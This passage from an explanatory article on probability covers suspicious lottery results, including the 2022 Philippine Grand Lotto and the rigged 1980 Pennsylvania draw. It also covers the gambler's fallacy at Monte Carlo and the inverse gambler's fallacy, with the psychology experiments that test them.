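The number of winners struck many people as even stranger than the winning numbers. Guido David, a mathematician at the University of the Philippines, put the chance of 433 winners at one in a number with 1,224 zeros. He assumed that every player was equally likely to choose any combination. Tao calculated that if the office had sold a million tickets, random choice would have produced 0.03 winners on average.

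Players don't choose at random, though. When David gave the figure, he also said that a neat mathematical combination may attract more bets than one with no pattern, according to Rappler. FlowingData's *Impossible or improbable lottery results* (2022) quotes Tao's explanation that many people play birthdays and other lucky numbers, or a simple pattern because it is easier than choosing at random. Nine is a lucky number in some cultures, and the multiples of nine lie along a diagonal on the Grand Lotto ticket, so a player can mark all six without doing any arithmetic. With a million tickets, about one in 2,300 would have had to carry the pattern to account for all the winners.

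The best evidence for this explanation comes from a lottery official, who told the Philippine Daily Inquirer that people had placed 264 bets on the same six numbers on 26 September, five days before they won. Anyone with inside information about the 1 October draw would have had no reason to play them earlier. However, the figure comes from the organisation under suspicion, and 169 more tickets had the combination on 1 October. More people may have played that day, but Tao could not get official sales figures to check.

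Many players have chosen the same numbers in other draws too. According to the Manila Times column, 1,326 people won second prize in another Philippine game in October 2005 by matching five of the numbers 3, 18, 23, 28, 37 and 42. They had copied the sample combination printed on the betting card. If the sixth number had matched too, they would have split the jackpot. In January 1995, 133 people in the United Kingdom shared a jackpot. The columnist also describes a carpenter who bet on 1-2-3-4-5-6 and on the first six multiples of eight, believing nobody else would have thought of them.

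The second-prize results on 1 October support the same conclusion. That prize went to 331 people who had five of the six numbers. Exactly five numbers match in 294 combinations, so a random ticket has about a 1 in 98,600 chance of winning it. At that rate, the office would have had to sell some 33 million random tickets to produce 331 winners. Those players had probably built their own combinations around the multiples of nine. A leak would explain the people who had all six numbers, but not why so many others had only five.

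Twelve winning tickets would be extremely unlikely in a fair draw. They were Lucky Picks, whose numbers a computer chooses at random, so players' habit of choosing the same numbers can't explain the wins. It would take about 348 million random tickets, on average, to produce twelve winners. Even if the office had sold ten million Lucky Picks for that draw, the chance of twelve winning would be below one in a hundred trillion.

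Something must therefore be wrong with the record of those tickets or with the randomness of the Lucky Pick. A clerical error or a badly programmed generator could explain them, and both happen far more often than once in a hundred trillion times. The twelve tickets aren't specific evidence of a fixed draw, because a cheat who knew the numbers would have marked them on the slip instead of letting a computer choose. An investigator should still have started with these tickets, but none of the officials and statisticians the newspaper quoted discussed them.

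### The critics' case

Much of the suspicion came from the lottery office's history. A New York Times report, republished in the NZ Herald, says that courts had convicted some lottery officials of bribery and other charges over the previous decade, and that in one case officials had pocketed prize money. The Philippine Daily Inquirer editorial *Improbable odds?* (2022) describes an allegedly rigged draw in September 1990 and says the chief investigator of that draw won the top prize a few weeks later. It also mentions accusations that officials diverted about 365 million pesos to an intelligence fund between 2008 and 2010.

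This history is a reason to start nearer the cynic's 50 per cent than the trusting person's 1 per cent, though diverting funds is a different skill from controlling numbered balls. The history doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. If a cheat was less likely than an honest machine to produce the multiples of nine, even the cynic should be a little less suspicious after the draw.

The office pointed out that staff weigh the balls beforehand, a government auditor and a civilian witness attend, and the draw is televised live. These safeguards reduce the chance that somebody tampered with the machine but do little to prevent ticket tampering. The Manila Bulletin's *Betting all combinations, access to root server* (2024) describes a Senate hearing in January 2024 at which Senator Raffy Tulfo suggested that someone with access to the central computer could create a winning ticket once the numbers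 were known. The office's general manager replied that staff move all bets to an offline computer when betting closes at 8:30 p.m.

The kind of fraud Tulfo suggested would leave the draw fair, so the pattern in the numbers isn't evidence for it. A forger would also do better to wait for a draw that nobody else had won. At the same hearing, Pimentel was still asking how 433 people could have won and how many distinct combinations players had bet on that day. Answers to those questions would have helped more than any calculation of odds.

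### How investigators exposed a rigged draw

On 24 April 1980 the Pennsylvania Lottery's three-digit Daily Number came up 666 in a rigged draw. The Butler Eagle's *Lottery scandal brought down beloved TV personality* describes how Nick Perry, the television announcer who hosted the draw, had a colleague inject paint into all the balls except the 4s and 6s. The heavier balls stayed at the bottom of the machines, which left eight possible results: 444, 446, 464, 466, 644, 646, 664 and 666.

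An honest draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 666 and a 1 in 100 chance of producing some triple, so a daily game should have three or four triples a year. The number alone was therefore not enough to show rigging. The size of the payout was not enough either, because triples are always popular. The lottery paid out a record 3.5 million dollars, or 338 per cent of the money bet that day, but it had paid 312 per cent in February 1979, when 888 came up. One bookmaker, Anthony Grosso, claimed that the 888 draw had also been fixed, but the grand jury brought charges only over 666.

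The large payout did raise suspicion. Rogers (1980), in *Memorandum and Order*, a court document from that August, mentions the "extraordinarily large" sum and the suggestions of a fix that followed. The evidence that sustained the suspicion came from the betting. According to the state police museum, PSP-HEMC, ticket sales had been heavily skewed towards combinations of 4s and 6s. The owner of the Dew Drop Inn, a bar, told investigators about customers who had bought hundreds of such tickets and made a strange phone call while there. The call had gone to the announcer's booth at Perry's television station. The same group had also bet more than 3,000 dollars with illegal bookmakers but never pressed for the more than 250,000 dollars they were owed.

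Unlike the pattern in the Philippine numbers, these bets were made before the draw. They covered eight of the 1,000 possible results. A fair draw had a 1 in 125 chance of producing one of those eight, whereas the doctored balls were almost certain to, so the result was about 125 times as likely under a fix as under a fair draw. That ratio alone would not prove a fix, since gamblers back lucky numbers every day and some of them win. The case is stronger because few gamblers buy thousands of tickets on the same eight numbers, and even fewer phone the studio while buying them.

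Physical evidence and testimony then confirmed the rigging. Investigators who studied tapes of the draw found that only the 4s and 6s were light enough to rise into the tube. The brothers who had bought the tickets testified in return for probation, and the colleague who had doctored the balls pleaded guilty. Perry and a lottery official, Edward Plevel, went to prison. Perry denied involvement until his death in 2003.

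The Pennsylvania cheats also had less reason than a Philippine cheat to avoid a popular number. The Daily Number paid 500 dollars for each dollar bet, however many people won, so other winners did not reduce the cheats' winnings. The argument from motive, which is strong for the Grand Lotto, is therefore weak for the Daily Number. A triple was still a bad result for Perry's group, because the record payout drew attention to the draw.

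Thirty years later, the state's four-digit game came up 7-7-7-7 and produced 3,107 winners. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lottery* (2010) reports that people again wondered whether the draw was fixed. A lottery spokeswoman answered that triples and quadruples had come up about as often as chance would predict over the lottery's history, and that never drawing them would be suspicious. Many people bet on repeated digits, so a large number of winners was also to be expected. When 7-7-7 came up in 2008, it had 36,099 winners, while an ordinary draw of 3-7-3 had 858.

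### The cost of noticing a pattern afterwards

Nobody had predicted multiples of nine before the Grand Lotto draw. People saw the numbers and then found the description that made them look strangest. Six consecutive numbers or six primes would have seemed remarkable to somebody too, so a fair estimate of how often chance produces something this striking has to include every such pattern.

A case from New York the same month shows how large the difference can be. On 27 October 2022 the state's Take Five game drew 18, 21, 30, 35 and 36 at midday and the same five numbers in the evening. The New York Post gave the odds as 1 in 331 billion. NeuroLogica Blog's *No Lottery Miracle* (2022) explains that somebody had mistakenly multiplied 1 in 575,757, the chance of any one combination, by itself. That gives the chance of both draws producing a combination named beforehand, but nobody had named one.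 Whatever came up at midday, the evening draw had a 1 in 575,757 chance of repeating it.

With the Grand Lotto it is harder to say what to count. Each row of this table describes the same draw truthfully.

| Description of the draw | Combinations that fit | Chance in an honest draw |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54 | 1 | 1 in 28,989,675 |
| The first six multiples of some number | 9 | 1 in 3,221,075 |
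| Six evenly spaced numbers | 275 | 1 in 105,417 |
| Six numbers that share a divisor greater than 2 | 20,749 | 1 in 1,397 |

The Grand Lotto should produce a combination of the last kind about once in nine years. That row counts too many combinations, because most of them would go unnoticed. Few people would spot that 6, 15, 21, 24, 39 and 51 are all divisible by three. The row of evenly spaced numbers counts too few, because it leaves out the 8,008 combinations of six primes and any shape that players might recognise on the ticket. The right figure lies between the two, and two careful people could disagree about it by a factor of ten.

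A Bayesian makes the same correction on the other side of the ratio, in the probability of the outcome if the process was rigged. The more patterns a cheat or a faulty machine might have produced, the less probable this particular one was, as with the trick deck that could repeat any of the 52 cards.

The number of opportunities matters as well. Downey (2023) observes in *What are the odds?* that the title question has a precise answer if it is about a royal flush in one particular hand of poker. For a player who is dealt a royal flush after ten years at the table, the relevant chance is that of getting at least one in all that time. The chance is 1 in 649,740 for a single deal of five cards, but about 1 in 13 over ten years of a hundred deals a week.

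Woodcock notes that many thousands of lottery draws take place worldwide each year and that almost none make international news. If ten thousand of them had the Grand Lotto's format, an evenly spaced set would turn up somewhere about every ten or eleven years. Tao made a similar point about the idea that a divine being had sent a sign through the lottery. The being could have used any of thousands of other lotteries, and allowing for them removes almost all of the roughly thousandfold increase in odds that the draw seems to give this idea.

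You can avoid these problems by choosing the description before you look. The Pennsylvania investigators had such a description in the cheats' bets, which were placed before the draw. The philosopher Peter Epstein has proposed a similar rule for evidence in general. Someone who suspected the Grand Lotto machine after 1 October could have written down "evenly spaced" and waited for the next draw, which produced 8, 10, 12, 14, 26 and 51. Those numbers are not evenly spaced, although someone who had written nothing down might have been struck by the four consecutive even numbers at the start.

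## What is the gambler's fallacy, and when is a streak evidence?

Waiting for the next draw is a good way to check a suspicion about a lottery machine, but gamblers often wait because they expect the next result to make up for earlier ones. On 18 August 1913, a roulette ball at the Monte Carlo casino landed on black 26 times in a row. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, players began betting heavily on red after about fifteen blacks. Mind Hacks' *what gambling monkeys teach us about human rationality* (2015) puts their losses in the millions, but MacTutor's *Mathematicians Of The Day* says only that the house "supposedly" made a fortune.

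The players committed the gambler's fallacy, which is believing that past results of independent trials make a different result due.

### Why red was not due

A Monte Carlo wheel has 18 black pockets, 18 red ones and a green zero, so a fair one lands on black with probability 18/37, or 48.6 per cent. If the spins are independent, the chance of n blacks in a row is (18/37)ⁿ. The chance of a 26th black after 25 is therefore

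P(26th black | 25 blacks) = (18/37)²⁶ / (18/37)²⁵ = 18/37

This is the same as on the first spin, and the chance of red is also still 18/37.

Before the first spin, 26 blacks in a row and 25 blacks followed by a red had the same chance, about 1 in 137 million. Nearly all of that improbability came from the first 25 spins, which had already happened by the last spin, but it makes the last black look almost impossible. Laplace explained this mistake with coin tosses some two hundred years ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Ten heads in a row is very improbable, and people who have just seen nine still think of that improbability when they predict the tenth toss, as if "carried back involuntarily to the origin of events".

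Anyone who bet on red late in the run had the same chance of winning as on any other spin. The belief cost players money because it led them to stake more. A player who bet one franc on red at the sixteenth spin and doubled the stake after every loss would have lost 2,047 francs by the 26th. Laplace described a similar scheme in the French lottery, where people kept betting on one number until it came up, staking enough each time for a win to cover all their losses. He objected that this did not improve the odds and put a large part of the player's fortune at risk in each draw.

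French players also rushed to bet on any number that had not come up for a long time. Italians did the same much more recently, when the number 53 did not appear in their state lottery for more than a year and a half. CHANCE's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy* recounts that the craze ended after 183 draws, by which time many people were heavily in debt and a few had killed themselves.

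Laplace had also met men who badly wanted a son and were dismayed to hear of boys born in the month when their own child was due. They thought that the numbers of boys and girls had to balance by the end of the month, so each boy already born made a girl more likely for them. Laplace compared this reasoning to drawing balls from an urn. If an urn holds five white and five black balls and you remove a white one, the chance that the next is black rises from 1/2 to 5/9. The comparison fails because births don't use up a fixed stock of boys. Laplace added that if many more boys than girls were born in a month, one might suspect a general cause favouring boys, which would make the next child more likely to be a boy.

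### How later results swamp an early lead

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads tends towards one half as you keep tossing a fair coin. This does not require extra tails to make up for ten heads at the start, because those ten tosses become a smaller and smaller fraction of the total. So the law does not support the gambler, though it may seem to. The table shows what to expect if each toss after the first ten has an even chance of landing heads.

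| Further tosses | Expected heads | Expected lead of heads over tails | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 15 of 20 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 60 of 110 | 10 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 510 of 1,010 | 10 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,010 of 10,010 | 10 | 50.05% |

The expected lead of ten doesn't shrink with more tosses, but it becomes a smaller part of the total. The gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow, according to CHANCE. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the two numbers differ by about 8 on average, and after 10,000 tosses by about 80. Meanwhile, the share of heads gets closer to one half, with the average distance falling from 4 percentage points to 0.4.

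The law also takes longer to work than most people expect. After ten tosses, the share of heads is outside the range from 48 to 52 per cent more than three quarters of the time. The share has a 95 per cent chance of being within that range only after about 2,400 tosses. Streaks are normal in shorter sequences. According to CHANCE, 100 tosses have a 97.2 per cent chance of including a run of at least five heads or five tails, and a 31.5 per cent chance of a run of at least eight. People who invent a "random" sequence of 100 tosses usually avoid runs of five or more.

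### When the wheel may be biased

All this assumes that the wheel is fair. If you are sure it is, a run of 26 blacks gives you no information about the next spin. If you have some doubt, the run is evidence that the wheel favours black, so you have reason to think another black more likely than before. Laplace made this point about the nine heads, which suggest that the coin favours heads and that a tenth head is therefore more probable than a tail.

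Suppose a player thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the wheel is biased to land on black 60 per cent of the time, and a 99 in 100 chance that it is fair. Each spin that lands on black multiplies the odds of bias by 0.6 ÷ (18/37), or about 1.23.

| Blacks in a row | Likelihood ratio for bias | Probability of bias | Forecast for another black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.2% | 48.8% |
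| 5 | 2.9 | 2.8% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 7.6% | 49.5% |
| 15 | 23 | 19% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 66 | 40% | 53.2% |
| 26 | 233 | 70% | 56.6% |

A bet on a colour pays even money, so it is worth making only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. For this player, black had become a slightly favourable bet by the fifteenth spin, around when the others at Monte Carlo were starting to bet on red.

The first black hardly changes the forecast, because a fair wheel lands on black almost half the time. Even when a fair wheel is compared with one that always lands on black, a single black has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, like one head for the two-headed coin. Seven blacks in a row raise the ratio above 100, but if the rigged wheel lands on black only 60 per cent of the time, it takes 22 in a row.

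Someone who thought there was one chance in a million that the wheel could land only on black should have been more than 99 per cent sure of it after 26 blacks in a row. The streak evidently ended there, so the next spin would have ruled out that hypothesis, though not a weaker bias toward black. A casino that could steer the ball would also have had a motive to keep it on black once most of the money was on red, a reason for suspicion that was absent in the Philippine lottery draw.

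A long run of black is evidence against the wheel having a tendency to change colour, which is what could have made red due. Leave the zero aside and suppose that the wheel changes colour 60 per cent of the time. It would then repeat a colour with probability 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a fair wheel. Fifteen blacks contain fourteen repeats, so they favour the fair wheel by (0.5/0.4)¹⁴, or about 23 to 1. By the 26th black the ratio is about 265 to 1, so the players had less reason to expect a change as the run went on.

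In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2024) defends a milder expectation of change. He considers people who don't know whether a process tends to repeat itself, tends to switch or is independent. If the process is in fact independent, they rule out the "streaky" hypotheses faster than the "switchy" ones, so for a while most of them expect too many switches. They expect a short streak to end but come to expect a long one to continue. In one of Dorst's examples, an office worker bets on which of two cars will get the front parking space the next day. The worker's uncertainty is reasonable because nobody knows exactly how drivers arrive at a car park. A roulette player is harder to excuse because they have good reason to think that one spin doesn't affect the next.

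Laplace also warned against seeing bias too readily. Some lottery players bet on the numbers that had come up most often, but when he checked several of these numbers, their frequencies were all within the range that chance would allow. Small biases take a lot of data to detect. If one roulette pocket comes up 1 time in 30 instead of 1 in 37, it takes about 6,500 spins, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of the bias. When two students, Albert Hibbs and Roy Walford, went to Reno in 1947 to find out whether roulette wheels were random, they therefore watched a large number of spins.

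### The law of small numbers

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people commit the gambler's fallacy because they expect even a small sample to look like the population it came from, as if the law of large numbers applied to small numbers too. They called this belief the "law of small numbers". Someone who holds it thinks a short series of coin tosses should contain about as many tails as heads, and so expects a tail after several heads.

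The economist Matthew Rabin modeled the idea mathematically in 2002. In his model, people treat independent trials as if they were drawing balls from a small urn without replacing them, which is the mistake Laplace found in the expectant fathers. If the urn holds five "heads" and five "tails", after one head they think the chance of a tail is 5/9.

An article in CHANCE disputes this explanation. If eight women and two men walk past your window, and you expect small samples to resemble the population, you should conclude that more women than men live in your town and expect the next person to be a woman. A gambler would expect a man. The article argues that opposite forecasts can't have the same cause. But the gambler already believes that half the town is men, while the other observer is trying to find out. Rabin's model can produce both errors, because people who don't know the true probability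 infer it from the sample and may read too much into it.

The fallacy is common outside the laboratory. Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, cite casino security footage showing that more than 65 per cent of roulette players bet against a colour that had come up five times in a row. They also cite a field experiment in which loan officers were more likely to reject an application if they had just accepted one. In some versions of the experiment, this effect caused wrong decisions in up to 9 per cent of cases. In an experiment described in *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), people showed the fallacy even though a bet that a fair coin would continue its streak paid strictly more than a bet that it would not.

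Experience may even encourage it, because of a quirk in short sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that if you take a finite sequence of independent tosses and calculate the share of heads among those that follow a streak of heads, the result is too low on average. Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show this, taking a single head as the streak. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTH and TTT, have no toss that follows a head. In the other six, the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head is:

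| Sequence | HHH | HHT | HTH | HTT | THH | THT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads after a head | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, even though four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads. The average is lower because it gives HTT, with one such toss, as much weight as HHH, with two. Someone who watches many short sequences and remembers an impression of each could therefore come to believe that heads tend to be followed by tails. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that this may help explain why the fallacy persists.

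### Do people believe it, or only bet on it?

Someone who thinks red and black are equally likely still has to pick one when asked what comes next, and may pick red after a run of blacks without thinking it more probable. Most experiments had asked people to predict the next outcome in this way, so they could not distinguish a false belief about the odds from a habit of guessing.

In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) ran five experiments, each with 150 American participants who saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. They collected both point predictions, such as "heads" for a coin, and probability forecasts, such as "60 per cent likely to be heads". They used truly independent sequences because expecting a reversal can be correct when outcomes depend on earlier ones.

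The point predictions showed a significant gambler's fallacy, but the probability forecasts for independent sequences did not. The researchers also could not reproduce the point predictions by sampling from the probabilities people gave. They concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide what to answer, not when they reason about probability. The preprint of *On the robustness and provenance of the gambler's fallacy* also reports a small fallacy in probability forecasts for sequences that were not independent, which seemed to come from a small proportion of participants.

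Two later analyses of the same data challenge that conclusion. van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced all the main results from the processed data and the original code. They agreed that point predictions and probability forecasts are fundamentally different, but found strong evidence of the gambler's fallacy in the probability forecasts. Participants expected the next ball to differ from the last one, and more strongly so as a streak grew longer. They did not have the raw data, so they could not check whether response times, failed attention checks or demographic differences affected the results.

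*A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* also finds strong evidence of the fallacy in the probability forecasts but, unlike the other reanalysis, disputes the supposed gap between these forecasts and people's guesses. Two existing types of model, one of them based on Tversky and Kahneman's idea of representativeness, account for both reasonably well. Neither reanalysis tested new participants, so an experiment with fresh data could still change these conclusions.

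People don't always expect a streak to end. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) reports six experiments in which participants saw sequences of eight outcomes from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. Some participants knew the underlying probability, some knew only that it was one of three equally likely values, and some knew nothing about it. Participants most often predicted that a streak would continue, and they expected this more strongly the longer the streak was. Those who didn't know the probability were right to shift their forecasts this way. But when participants knew that a random device had a fixed 50 per cent chance of each outcome, they leaned towards expecting the streak to end, which is the mistake the players made at Monte Carlo.

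## What is the inverse gambler's fallacy?

The players at Monte Carlo used the spins they had watched to predict the next one. People can make a similar mistake in the other direction, using one result they saw to draw a conclusion about trials they never saw. Ian Hacking named this the inverse gambler's fallacy in 1987 and illustrated it with a story about dice, though his target was an argument in cosmology.

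*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) quotes a story in which a kibitzer, or meddling onlooker, invites a gambler to bet on whether the coming roll is the first of the night or there have been many already. The gambler asks to see the roll before betting, and the kibitzer, who is "no fool", agrees for a small fee. The dice land on double six, and the gambler decides there must have been "quite a few rolls".

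The gambler is right that a double six is more likely to occur in a long session than in a single roll, but that has no bearing on the bet. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, traces the gambler's mistake to the error behind the ordinary gambler's fallacy, treating the chance of a double six on one particular roll as if it depended on the other rolls.

### Why the fee bought nothing

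Suppose the dice are fair and the rolls are independent. Then, however many rolls came before,

P(double six on this roll | n earlier rolls) = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36

The likelihood ratio for a hundred earlier rolls against none is therefore 1/36 divided by 1/36, or 1, so by Bayes' theorem the odds do not change. If the gambler thought the two hypotheses equally probable before the dice landed, they are still equally probable after the double six.

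Imagine 72 dice tables. At 36 of them, the players are about to make their first roll, and at the other 36 they have been rolling for hours. The players at each table now roll a pair of dice once. On average, one double six comes up at the new tables and one at the old tables, so a visitor who sees a double six can't tell which sort of table it is.

If a double six made a long night more probable, every other result would have to make it slightly less probable. The gambler would then have to treat 35 rolls out of 36 as slight evidence that the evening had only just begun, whatever the time.

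Hacking's gambler was wrong about past rolls. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler’s Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, notes White's point that someone can make the same mistake about simultaneous or future rolls. For example, a double six at the nearest table is no evidence of how many other tables are in use or how long the players will stay.

Friederich adds that the inference is fallacious if the outcomes neither influence each other nor have a common cause, and so are independent. The proof needs only a weaker assumption, that the chance of this outcome is the same however many other trials there were. For example, cards dealt from one deck are not independent, but the tenth card from a shuffled deck has the same 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades as the first. If a dealer turns up that ace, you learn nothing about how many cards the dealer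 has already put aside face down.

The inference would be sound for a slot machine whose odds, unlike those of ordinary dice, improved the longer people had played since the last jackpot. Someone who walked up to such a machine and saw it pay out would have good reason to think many unsuccessful plays had come before.

### "This roll" and "some roll"

Now suppose that the gambler sees no dice at all, but asks a truthful waiter whether anyone has rolled a double six at that table tonight, and the waiter says yes. That answer is evidence of a long night. The chance that n rolls include at least one double six is

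P(some roll is a double six | n rolls) = 1 − (35/36)ⁿ

| Rolls tonight | Chance that the latest roll is a double six | Chance that some roll is a double six | Likelihood ratio of "some roll", against a single roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 8.8 |
| 25 | 0.028 | 0.51 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.94 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | nearly 1 | 36 |

If the gambler thought one roll and a hundred rolls were equally likely, the waiter's answer should raise the probability of a hundred rolls to about 97 per cent.

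The gambler who watched the dice also knows that someone has rolled a double six tonight, since it follows from what they saw. They can't use that fact in the same way because they know something more specific, which is that this roll was the double six. The rule of total evidence requires us to judge a hypothesis on everything we know, not on a weaker statement that follows from it. The arithmetic shows what goes wrong if we ignore the rule:

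P(this roll) = P(some roll) × P(this roll, given that some roll was a double six)

The chance that the gambler sees a double six is the chance that there is one at some point tonight, multiplied by the chance that, if so, the roll the gambler watched is a double six. With one roll tonight, this is 1/36 × 1. With a hundred, it is about 0.94 × 0.0295, which is also 1/36. The longer night makes the first factor about 34 times larger and the second about 34 times smaller. Someone who commits the inverse gambler's fallacy counts only the increase.

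In an example from White, you feel sick and wonder why, and somebody suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking makes it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, and you know that someone does, because you do. But it doesn't make you any more likely to feel sick, so your nausea is no evidence about Adam. Isaacs and colleagues reject White's conclusion about the universe but accept his point about Adam.

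Isaacs and colleagues do warn about expressions such as "this one", because whether an outcome is independent of the number of trials can depend on how we pick out the trial. They show this with a specially defined name for a universe, but a similar example works with dice. Let "Lucky" be the name of tonight's first roll if that roll is a double six or the only roll, and otherwise the name of the second. The chance that Lucky is a double six is 1/36 on a night with one roll and 71/1,296, nearly twice as high, on a night with two. So if you hear that Lucky was a double six, you have some evidence that there were two rolls, because the definition skips a first roll that isn't a double six if there is a second.

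Hacking's gambler does not have this problem, because "this roll" meant the coming roll before anyone knew the result. The case is harder when the observers could only have seen a success.

### Rigged dice and long nights

The gambler can still learn something about the dice from the double six. A pair rigged to land on double six every time was certain to produce this result, while a fair pair had a 1 in 36 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 36 in favour of rigging. If one pair in a thousand is rigged in this way, the probability that this pair is rigged rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

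Rigging the dice makes this particular double six more probable, but rolling many times does not, though both can seem to explain a remarkable result. The chance is 1 in 36 on every roll of fair dice, whether the first or the hundredth, and 1 on every roll of the rigged dice. A gambler who becomes more suspicious of the dice after a double six is reasoning well, even if the suspicion is still small.

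Repeated flipping was a good explanation of Derren Brown's film of ten heads because Brown chose which ten flips viewers saw. The gambler's case is different because nobody chose the roll for its result.

A double six can be indirect evidence about the length of the evening if that length is connected to whether the dice are fair. Suppose that players always notice dice that land only on double six and remove them long before the hundredth roll. A pair still in use after a hundred rolls is then certainly fair, while a pair on its first roll has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rigged. A double six is therefore about 1.035 times as likely on the first roll as after a hundred rolls, which makes it weak evidence for a short evening, the opposite of what the gambler concluded.

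### Why a long night seems to explain the double six

White argues that a double six at a dice table is not evidence that the table has been busy for hours, because a hypothesis can make an event less surprising without gaining any support from it. It is easy to think otherwise, since the double six would seem less remarkable if we learned that the table had been busy.

His example is a stray bullet. You are alone when someone fires a gun from far away, and the bullet hits you. This is very surprising if you assumed nobody was out to get you. It would be less surprising in a large crowd, since the bullet might well hit somebody, and that could as easily be you. Now suppose it is too dark to tell whether you are alone or in a crowd. Being hit gives you no reason to think there are people around you, because their presence would not have made a stray bullet any more likely to hit you.

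A crowd can make it less surprising that a bullet hits you without making the hit more probable. On Horwich's account, surprise depends on a believable rival explanation, which here is that someone aimed at you. Suppose a stray bullet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting you, and an aimed shot always hits its target. If you are alone, the hit favours an aimed shot over a stray one by 10,000 to 1. If you are one of 100 people and the gunman was equally likely to have aimed at any of them, the ratio falls to 100 to 1. The crowd weakens the case for an aimed shot, but the chance that a stray bullet hits you is still 1 in 10,000.

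Being hit can even make it less probable that you are in a crowd, although a crowd would make the hit less surprising. If one shot in 10,000 is aimed, whether or not there is a crowd, then a bullet is about twice as likely to hit you when you are alone.

The dice case is similar. If you know that the same pair has been used all evening without complaint, you have less reason to suspect that it is rigged, so another double six seems less remarkable, even though it is just as improbable as it would have been on the first roll.

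White proposes testing the point with a bet, using paintballs instead of bullets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you stand blindfolded in a field alone or with 49 other people. Someone then fires one paintball at random, which has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting any given person. Whenever it hits you, you bet at even odds that you are not alone. In 20,000 rounds, you will be alone about 10,000 times and in the crowd about 10,000 times, and the ball will hit you in about 100 rounds of each kind. In the long run you break even, as you would if you bet before the paintball was fired.

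A spectator who can't see the field knows only that the ball hit somebody, while you know that it hit you. The spectator does have a winning strategy, which is to bet on the crowd. The ball hits a lone player in about 100 rounds and some member of the crowd in about 5,000, so that bet wins about 98 per cent of the time.

If we count everybody who takes part, people in crowds outnumber the others by 50 to 1, both among those the paintball hits and among those it misses, because crowds contain more people. Getting hit therefore doesn't change the odds, even for a player who starts out thinking that a crowd is 50 times as probable.

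### Experiments on guessing the past

Many people give answers like those of Hacking's fictional gambler. In *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. Some read that all five flips landed heads, and others read that three landed heads and two landed tails. The students then estimated how many times the man had flipped the coin before they came in. Any guess is defensible, but it should not depend on how the five flips landed. The average estimate was 16.2 after five heads and 8.7 after the mixed result.

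In a second study, 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino and estimated how many times he had already rolled. Their average estimates were 34.2 if they read that he had rolled three sixes, 10.6 for two sixes on two dice, and 3.2 for two sixes and a three. They gave a higher estimate for two sixes on two dice, which looked more unusual, than for two sixes and a three on three dice, which is half as probable. In Oppenheimer and Monin's simulations, it took a median of 25 throws to get the two sixes and 51 to get the two sixes and a three.

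Oppenheimer and Monin suggest that people have no way to work out how long the man has been playing, so they consider an easier question, which is how long they would expect to wait for a result like that. That would be the right question if he had to keep rolling until three sixes came up, but not if you just happened to walk in on him.

The dice result has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the comparison of three sixes with two sixes and a three, using 5,942 people in 36 samples, some in laboratories and some online. The gap between the two groups was 0.61 standard deviations, close to the original 0.69. It was statistically significant in 83 per cent of the samples and never significant in the opposite direction.

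The repetition doesn't show how the participants understood the question, since they read the same scenario. Matthews (2010), in *The gambler's fallacy in retrospect*, suggests that they may have misread it as asking how many rolls it takes to get such a result. If so, some of them gave sensible answers to that question.

Matthews avoided the ambiguity by asking about one specific flip. Some of his 207 participants read that a fair coin had landed heads four times in a row, and guessed either the next flip or the flip just before the streak. On average they leaned towards tails, just as strongly for the earlier flip as for the next one. Others read about a basketball player who usually makes half his shots and had just made four in a row, and they showed no overall lean. In all the groups, the most common answer was that both outcomes were equally likely. This is good evidence that people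 make the ordinary gambler's fallacy about the past as well as the future, but only indirect evidence about the inverse fallacy, since participants didn't estimate how many flips there had been.

People also do better when they can see that two results call for the same answer. Oppenheimer and Monin asked 31 people at the Princeton student centre to estimate how many rolls had come before a roll of three sixes and before a roll of 2, 4 and 5. The average estimates were 20.4 and 12.7, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text describes the first as more than three times the second. Half of them gave the same number for both.

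A final study used everyday stories. Thirty-one Princeton students and staff read that someone had done something with either a common or an uncommon result, and estimated how often the person had done it before. Fifteen stories were usable, and overall the estimates were higher after uncommon results. These are the median answers for eight of them, from Oppenheimer and Monin:

| Story | Uncommon result | Common result |
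|---|---|---|
| A man buys a lottery ticket | wins: 150 | does not win: 11 |
| A man buys a bottle of soda | wins a prize: 150 | no prize: 1 |
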